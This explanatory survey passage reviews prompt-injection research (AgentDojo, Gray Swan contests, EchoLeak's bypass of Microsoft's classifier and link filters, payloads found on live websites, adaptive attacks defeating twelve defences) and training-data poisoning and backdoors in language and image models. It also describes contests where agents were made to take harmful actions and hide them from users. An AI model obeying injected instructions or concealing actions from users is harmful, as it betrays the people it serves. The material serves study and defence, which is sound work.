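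After each run, a program checks what has changed, such as whether money has left the account. The researchers didn't want a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The main attack was a short message telling the agent that it had to do another task before the user's. This worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o 45.8% of the time. Addressing the model and the user by name raised the rate to 47.7%, but getting the user's name wrong cut it to 23.2%, so an attacker who doesn't know the name would do better to leave it out. The rate in Slack was 92%, perhaps because attackers there controlled much of what the agent read. One of the attacker's travel goals, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, was never achieved.

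More capable models tended to be easier to attack. A weaker model may follow the injection and then bungle the attacker's task.

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). But the original study reused the same generic attack messages with every model, and a motivated attacker would keep rewording them.

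### Contests with prize money

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran the contest with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had listed.

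Some participants attacked the agent directly as its user, and others hid instructions in material the agent would read. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

Many attacks imitated the developer's instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can misidentify who wrote a passage. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already considered and approved the request.

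The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

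*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with a harder task for attackers. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and then hide it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

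The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

The contest favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which command they had to trigger, and could try again at once. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant has none of these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and say the results don't measure how often attacks happen. But successes came at about the same rate throughout the contest, so the participants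 don't seem to have been running out of weaknesses to exploit.

### Figures from the developers

Developers publish figures on how often prompt injection succeeds against some of their new models. The table below gives Anthropic's figures for three versions of Claude, as reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (The Decoder), VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The figures in the last row come from OpenAI.

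| Model and test | Success in one attempt | At least one success in several |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks collected by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding agent | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent working a graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| The same agent with safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
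| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | – | 8.5% in 15 |

The first row shows why the number of attempts matters. If attempts were independent, an attack that works 4.7% of the time would succeed at least once in 100 tries about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, so Opus 4.5 must have resisted some scenarios however often the attacker tried. The middle rows show that resistance also depends heavily on the agent's task, since the same model appeared to resist every attack when coding but did poorly when operating a screen.

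Anthropic and OpenAI both used Gray Swan's test, on Opus 5 and Astra respectively, but they probably ran it differently. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 27.0% over 15 attempts in OpenAI's document and 20.0% in Anthropic's. It's safer to compare each model with its predecessors in the same document. By that measure, both companies improved quickly. Over 15 attempts, Anthropic's score fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, and OpenAI's fell from 27.0% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra.

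The Astra test used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks that people had written for contests earlier in 2026. An attacker who studied Astra itself might do better. Gray Swan also gives developers the contest attacks on their own models to help them improve those models, so developers may have trained later models on attacks closely resembling those in the test.

OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In those tests, the share of indirect injections that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In another OpenAI test, agents encountered a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

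Browsers are a severe test because agents in them read whatever strangers have published. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

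Buyers can't easily compare companies either. VentureBeat reviewed what the companies disclosed about models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, Google nothing on injection for Gemini 3, and Meta results on AgentDojo.

### EchoLeak and other flaws in products

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. The attack began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then got Copilot to leak confidential information through the address of an image.

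Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if for the human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch theirs. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

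In 2023, Greshake and colleagues argued that prompt injection could be used to steal data from a mailbox, and EchoLeak later became a working attack of this kind on a major product. EchoLeak does not show how often such attacks would succeed, because researchers publish the route that worked and leave out their failures, but one reliable route is enough to expose a company's files.

Dziemian and colleagues cite several more demonstrations of prompt injection on products in 2024 and 2025, many of them by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2026, Choi and colleagues' forged-data attacks succeeded against products whose developers had already spent years working on prompt injection.

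### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, used Gemini to assess whether each passage seemed out of place, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection.

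Many of the real injections were jokes, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Some asked assistants to add helpful context to a summary or to recommend a business over its rivals. Others tried to keep AI away, one by sending agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought these unlikely to work. It also found few signs that attackers had adopted the data theft techniques researchers published in 2025.

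The number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so the count could have started at a handful of pages or many thousands. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. It also contains no email, so an attack like EchoLeak would never appear in it. A search for familiar phrases would also miss forged data like the data Choi and colleagues used. The scan is therefore fairly good evidence about crude attacks on the open web, but very weak evidence about attacks on chosen victims.

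Forcepoint, which sells security software, published its own examples the same month. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten hostile passages from live websites. One gives an agent a PayPal link and step-by-step instructions to send $5,000. Another directs payments to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete what may be a backup directory.

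The rest vary. One site contains a hidden instruction to refuse to answer and write a poem about corn instead. Another has an instruction to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" repeatedly. The passage with the request for a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", hackers' term for the prize in a practice contest, so that page may well be a puzzle.

Sewani thinks the wording shared between sites is a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Copying would explain it just as well, since the phrases have circulated publicly for years. Google mostly found individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Neither report identifies a victim or a loss, and a $5,000 payment request on a page doesn't show that any agent paid.

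Site owners also use injections defensively. Palo Alto Networks opens its article on web injections by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes.

### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

Most published defences try to stop the model from following injected text, or to detect that text first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve defences, two of which were mainly for jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, and more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand in a contest.

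| Defence against injection | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
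| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same commands | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo's fixed set, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. These results repeat what happened with image classifiers, where attacks on a defence often had a low success rate only because nobody had tried hard to break it.

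One successful injection was a note saying that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. The note is hard to detect because nothing in it sounds hostile. A detector strict enough to block notes like this would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

Repeating the user's request fails for a similar reason. The attacker can present the malicious task as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user wants, so emphasizing the user's request doesn't help.

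Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let the automated attacks on detectors see each detector's confidence score. Criminals will often have less computing power and information. The researchers chose these conditions to test whether a defence could be broken at all, and left the question of what resources that would take for later work. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

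Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attacks Google found on the web were unsophisticated, and a filter for familiar phrases would probably stop many of them. The EchoLeak attack had to get around a classifier, which took at least some effort. Google therefore uses detectors in Gemini alongside training and safeguards in the surrounding software, so that an attack has to get past several layers.

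The low rates for Opus 5 and Astra don't contradict these results. Those models are newer, and OpenAI says it trained Astra against an attacker that searches for weaknesses during training. Nasr and colleagues note that only this kind of training made image classifiers meaningfully more robust. But the low rates come from Gray Swan's fixed collection, so they can't show how well the new models would resist the adaptive attacks that beat the twelve defenses.

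### Asking the user first

An agent can also ask for the user's approval before it does anything serious. OpenAI gives Astra a written policy on when to ask, for instance before some purchases or messages. The company tested the policy in simulated workplaces where unclear instructions and complicated permissions could cause an agent to make mistakes. The tests were more about carelessness than injection, but the two can cause some of the same harms.

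The policy cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions does little good if they don't know what they are approving, as Choi and colleagues showed with their attacks on coding agents. A user who has to approve fifty harmless steps a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. Agents also keep a record of every action, but Dziemian and colleagues note that it is often too long and complicated for a person to check.

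### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Developers who use containment assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and they design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can't do much.

A simple defense in AgentDojo makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything from outside. If the user wants a summary of their mail, the agent selects the tool for reading mail and loses access to the one for sending it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, because many tasks only involve reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something.

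In 17% of their cases, though, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The method also fails when an agent can't know which tools it will need until it has read something. Debenedetti and colleagues raised, but didn't test, the possibility that in a long session an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user set a task that required the tool the attack needed.

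Willison proposed a stricter separation in April 2023, the month after NIST published its draft taxonomy. One model would have the tools but never read untrusted text, and a second would read the text but have no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, develops this idea. Suppose a user asks for a contract to go to the address in a client's latest email:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the address from it and sends the contract there.
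2. The second model reads the email and returns the address. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. It labels the address as coming from an email.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a rule. The company might allow contracts to go only to addresses in its client directory, unless the user approves an exception.

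Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program was written before either model read the email. They could still make the second model return the attacker's address, which the rule in the last step is meant to catch. The rule checks where the data came from, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do regardless of where its data came from. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent email out secrets. CaMeL, however, writes its programs in a reduced form of Python, and some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, so the paper recommends a language built for the purpose. Somebody also has to write CaMeL's rules, and a rule that allows too much won't stop an attack.

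Nasr and colleagues didn't include a design of this kind among their twelve, although five of the researchers had helped write the CaMeL paper. Their results therefore aren't evidence for or against containment.

### Can anyone remove the flaw completely?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be stopped entirely, and thinks developers can only make it less likely to confuse a model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, but the same article suggests that Opus 5 may have solved it for browsers.

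The falling rates are progress, since attackers need more attempts for each success, but they don't show whether the flaw can be removed. Even a 0.2% success rate is one in 500, which a bank wouldn't accept for wrong guesses at a password. Sending email costs little, and at that rate an attacker who emails 100,000 similar assistants can expect to hijack about 200 of them.

Supporters of containment can accept all of this, because their guarantees come from the software around the model. If the software never lets the agent send a contract to an address taken from an email, it doesn't matter how persuasive the email is. David C also recommends limiting the damage, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. How much useful work an agent can do under such rules remains in dispute.

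An assistant that summarises mail can do nearly all of its work under a rule that untrusted text must not determine which actions it takes. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that has to act on what it reads. A programmer who tells a coding agent to apply the fix described in a stranger's bug report wants untrusted text to determine which commands the agent runs, so the rule would also block the work.

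Containment also does little to prevent false answers. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes a model always recommend that hotel. The agent gives its user bad advice even though it uses only the tools it should and sends nothing to anyone else.

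## How much training data must an attacker control to poison a model?

Ruining a model for all its users usually takes a large share of its training data. Making it fail on one chosen input, or only when a certain phrase appears, takes far less, sometimes a single example. For years most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could get bad examples into the data. In 2023 researchers showed how an outsider might do it.

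### Three aims

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 100,000 emails, some of them supplied by an attacker. The attacker may want to make the filter so unreliable that staff switch it off. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker submits spam labelled as legitimate and legitimate mail labelled as spam. Oprea and Vassilev note that degrading a model's overall performance this way requires poisoning a large percentage of the training set.

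Other attackers want to change only a few chosen predictions. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a filter to treat a competitor's email as spam. The retailer can't edit the competitor's email, so an evasion attack is impossible, but the retailer can send mail to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. If the attacker targets a group of inputs, the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the group's size.

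The third aim is a backdoor. For example, the attacker might want any email with a certain phrase in its signature to pass as legitimate. The backdoor works on future messages, provided the attacker can add the phrase to them.

Developers will usually notice general damage because the model's accuracy falls. Data sanitization removes suspicious examples before training. One early form tests whether adding an example lowers accuracy and discards the example if it does. This takes a lot of computation, and it misses poisoned examples that don't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which are the kind the other two aims require.

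### How a network learns a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and raised its label by one, so that a 7 with the bright pixel became an "8". Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. In effect, training looked for parameters that minimise

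the sum of L(f(x), y) over clean images + the sum of L(f(x + trigger), y′) over altered copies

where y is the correct label and y′ the attacker's. A clean 7 and its altered copy differ only in the corner pixel, so the network can get both right only by detecting that pixel. Detecting it does no harm on clean images, where the corner is always dark. When Gu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that some of its first-layer filters, which respond to small patterns, had specialised in the trigger.

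The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the network gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

They repeated the attack on a detector of US road signs, using triggers the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network misclassified 90.3% of altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck to it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker can choose almost any object as the trigger and train the network to respond to it, whereas the printed stickers in evasion attacks need a carefully calculated pattern. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings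 as triggers for face recognition, according to NIST (2025).

Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, though accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A buyer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the drop, but wouldn't have learned from it that a yellow square was the trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was the contractor who trained the network and controlled all the data and training settings, so the paper doesn't establish how little data an outsider would need. In the digit experiments, they reported success with altered images making up as little as 10% of the training set, far more than most outsiders could supply.

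### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through that training data would see stop signs labelled as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning every label is correct, so a human check finds nothing wrong. Shafahi and colleagues started with a photograph of a dog, b, and a photograph of a fish, t, that they wanted a network to call a dog. They searched for

the image x that minimises |F(x) − F(t)|² + β|x − b|²

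where F(x) is the list of numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. The first term makes the network represent x as it represents the fish. The second keeps x looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A person labels x "dog", which is right. When the network trains on it, the boundary between the categories shifts to put x among the dogs, and the fish goes with it. Nobody has touched the photograph of the fish.

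The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a single poisoned image among about 1,800 clean ones. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But the setting was unusually favourable to the attacker. The researchers retrained only the last layer of a ready-made network, and that layer had 2,048 weights to fit about 1,800 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When they retrained all the layers of another network, the early layers learned to tell the poisoned image from its target. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to succeed up to 60% of the time.

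*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes how to plant a backdoor using correctly labelled pictures. If an attacker adds a trigger to an ordinary picture of a dog, the network can recognise the dog and ignore the trigger. The paper's attack therefore also alters the picture to make the dog hard to recognise, so that the trigger is the easiest clue to the label.

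NIST reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use mislabelled ones. But *Narcissus* (2022) reports a working clean-label attack that poisoned only 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set of 50,000. The attacker needed examples only from the category they wanted the network to output. *Checkerboard* (2026) takes even less effort because its trigger comes from a formula, so the attacker doesn't have to train a substitute model first. It also did better than earlier clean-label attacks that kept their changes similarly small.

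### Buying part of a dataset

Shortly before NIST opened its call, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (February 2023) examined how an attacker could get poisoned data into a real training set, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images, which developers must download from the original websites. Some of those sites' domain names expire after the list is compiled, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses before a developer downloads them.

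Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. They also found that on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, after almost a year of collection, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

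The buyer of a domain can change the pictures but not the captions in the published list. An attacker who wants a model to mistake one object for another therefore looks for domains whose captions already name the second object. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. They then trained a model to match pictures to text, and it misclassified the chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

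They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Even counting only visitors who behaved like someone downloading an entire collection, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

But the researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match in the smaller collection belonged to a domain speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, they could check only a few thousand domains by hand, so that part of the search could have missed a careful attacker.

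The obvious defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters it. The publisher lists a hash for every image, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the collections now include hashes. The check stops this attack completely, but it also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

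Hash checks also detect only changes made after the publisher calculated the hashes, so they miss an attacker's picture that was already on the site.

### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which are published twice a month for English. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but about a third of reversions take longer than an hour, and any vandalism present when an article is copied stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article and make an edit shortly beforehand.

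They estimated from these figures that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They based the estimates on records of past edits and made none themselves. They also doubted that anyone could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, since the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals.

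Copying the articles in random order would make the timing harder to predict. A more thorough fix would hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before release. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. It wouldn't catch edits that look reasonable to human readers. It also wouldn't work for Common Crawl, the public web archive, because nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole.

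### One hundred poisoned instructions

Attackers can poison instruction-tuning data as well as pretraining data, because some of the requests and answers that developers use for instruction tuning come from users or from public collections that anyone may contribute to. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (May 2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a model judge text to be positive whenever it mentioned James Bond.

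They chose their poisoned examples by thinking about a much simpler model, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up to get a score s. A positive total means a positive text. When this model trains on a text labelled "positive", the push on the trigger phrase's weight is

n / (1 + e^s)

where n is the number of times the phrase appears. A text that the model already considers positive, with s = 3, gives a push of about 0.05 per mention. A text that it considers negative, with s = −3, gives 0.95. The best poison therefore mentions Bond often and sounds hostile, but has the label "positive". For a clean-label attack, Wan and colleagues looked for lukewarm praise, such as a review that calls the characters bland but credits Bond with saving the film.

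They trained models on ten datasets, five of them poisoned, and tested the models on thirteen other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. With 100 mislabelled examples, a model classified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning Bond as positive. With correctly labelled examples, the figure was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

Wan and colleagues' 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the total, because they used only about 500 examples from each dataset. They found that larger models were easier to poison in the James Bond attack, but when they tried to make models fail at every kind of task, the average score dropped by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a subtler attack that changes only the instructions, not the answers, for example by rewriting them in a biblical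 style.

Wan and colleagues also tried to filter the poison out. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, because the model assigns their labels a low probability. After two passes through the data, discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. A model retrained on the rest got 35.2% of the Bond texts wrong, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. After six passes, however, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them meant discarding 53.2% of the data, slightly worse than discarding examples at random.

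Stopping training early worked better against the attack. After two passes instead of ten, the model got only 21.4% of the Bond texts wrong, but its accuracy was 4.5 points lower. A developer would have to accept that loss without knowing whether anybody had poisoned the data.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (June 2023) studied the poisoning of chatbots that answer open-ended questions. Such questions have no single right answer, so a reviewer can't find the poison by looking for wrong labels. The problem was still current in 2026, when *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* proposed a defence for instruction-tuned models and described data from human annotators and open collections as especially exposed.

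### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned pretraining data as a percentage of the total. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of the data. Needing a fixed percentage seemed to make large models hard to poison, because developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of it soon becomes more than an attacker could write.

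Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the main models about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model that writes normally until it sees the trigger and then produces gibberish.

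One hundred documents failed. With 250, the attack worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models even learned the backdoor at about the same point in training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the old and new ways of counting compare as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Share filled by 250 documents |
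|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

An attacker who needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data must plant more documents as the dataset grows. But if 250 documents are always enough, a larger dataset requires no extra work, and a developer who collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to put them.

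Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. They trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

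The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading systems, so nobody knows whether the number stays constant at that scale. Producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files in a particular situation might need more examples. Training on clean text afterwards slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

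They also put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it past the developer's filters, and a filter for low-quality text should remove a page of random tokens. Getting the poison onto the right page isn't easy either. If 6.5% of well-timed Wikipedia edits reach a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 of them in, and somebody would probably notice. Expired domains look more promising, since an attacker who buys one can leave a page up for as long as necessary.

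Even a fixed number of poisoned documents can be too many for some defences that change the training itself. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training to limit how much any single example can affect the result. If one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, then k examples can change it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one poisoned example can raise the probability of an outcome by at most about 11%, but the limit for 250 examples is a factor of about 70 billion, which is too large to guarantee any protection.

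Another defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. With 1,001 models, 250 poisoned documents could corrupt at most 250 votes, well short of a majority. This is practical for a small spam filter, but not for a language model that takes months to train.

### False facts are different from triggers

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of a language model's training text with medical misinformation generated by a language model. They used no trigger. In one test, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital using those tests would not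 have detected the poisoning. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful passages.

The 250-document result may not apply to this kind of poisoning. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so adding more clean data does not contradict what the model has learned about it. But vaccines are a common topic, and a larger training set will contain a greater number of accurate articles about them. An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim may therefore still have to add more poisoned documents as the training set grows.

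### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. They needed only Gmail accounts and a button that Google had provided. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of poisoning, but some of its worst posts are poor evidence about training data because they only repeated what Twitter users had told it to repeat.

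Artists have used poisoning in self-defence. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, changes an image so slightly that people hardly notice, but the change misleads an image generator that trains on it. A picture of a dog keeps the caption "dog", but the model represents it as something like a cat, which resembles Shafahi and colleagues' trick with the fish. Nightshade's developers posted their paper in October 2023, weeks after NIST's deadline, and reported that fewer than 100 such images could spoil one subject in a leading image generator. So few are enough because even a collection of billions of images contains relatively few of any one subject.

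Nightshade came out in January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days, but the downloads don't show that it damaged any commercial model. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, which detects and removes Nightshade's changes, so a company can probably clean the images before training on them. Cleaning them takes extra work, and Nightshade was partly meant to make unlicensed images more expensive to use.

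The Pravda network is harder to judge. This group of websites republishes pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Some researchers concluded that the articles were written mainly for language models to read, since the network had few human visitors.

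Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned a Pravda site. Most of these mentions were in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered, which suggests that the chatbots used the network because they had no better sources. The two tests used different questions, so their percentages don't directly contradict each other.

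Neither figure shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that finds a Pravda article can repeat its claims without having trained on them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search off and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing.

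## Can a model obtained from someone else carry an attack inside it?

A downloaded model's file can contain code that takes over the computer when somebody opens it, and its parameters can make the model misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen. Criminals have already spread malicious code through a model-sharing site. Nobody seems to have documented a real victim of tampered parameters, but such tampering is also much harder to notice.

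Most organisations can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they download one that somebody else has trained and often train it a little more on their own data. The largest source is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. It hosted over 1.8 million models when Kellas, Li and colleagues studied how people share them (*PickleBall*, 2025).

### Code that runs when the file opens

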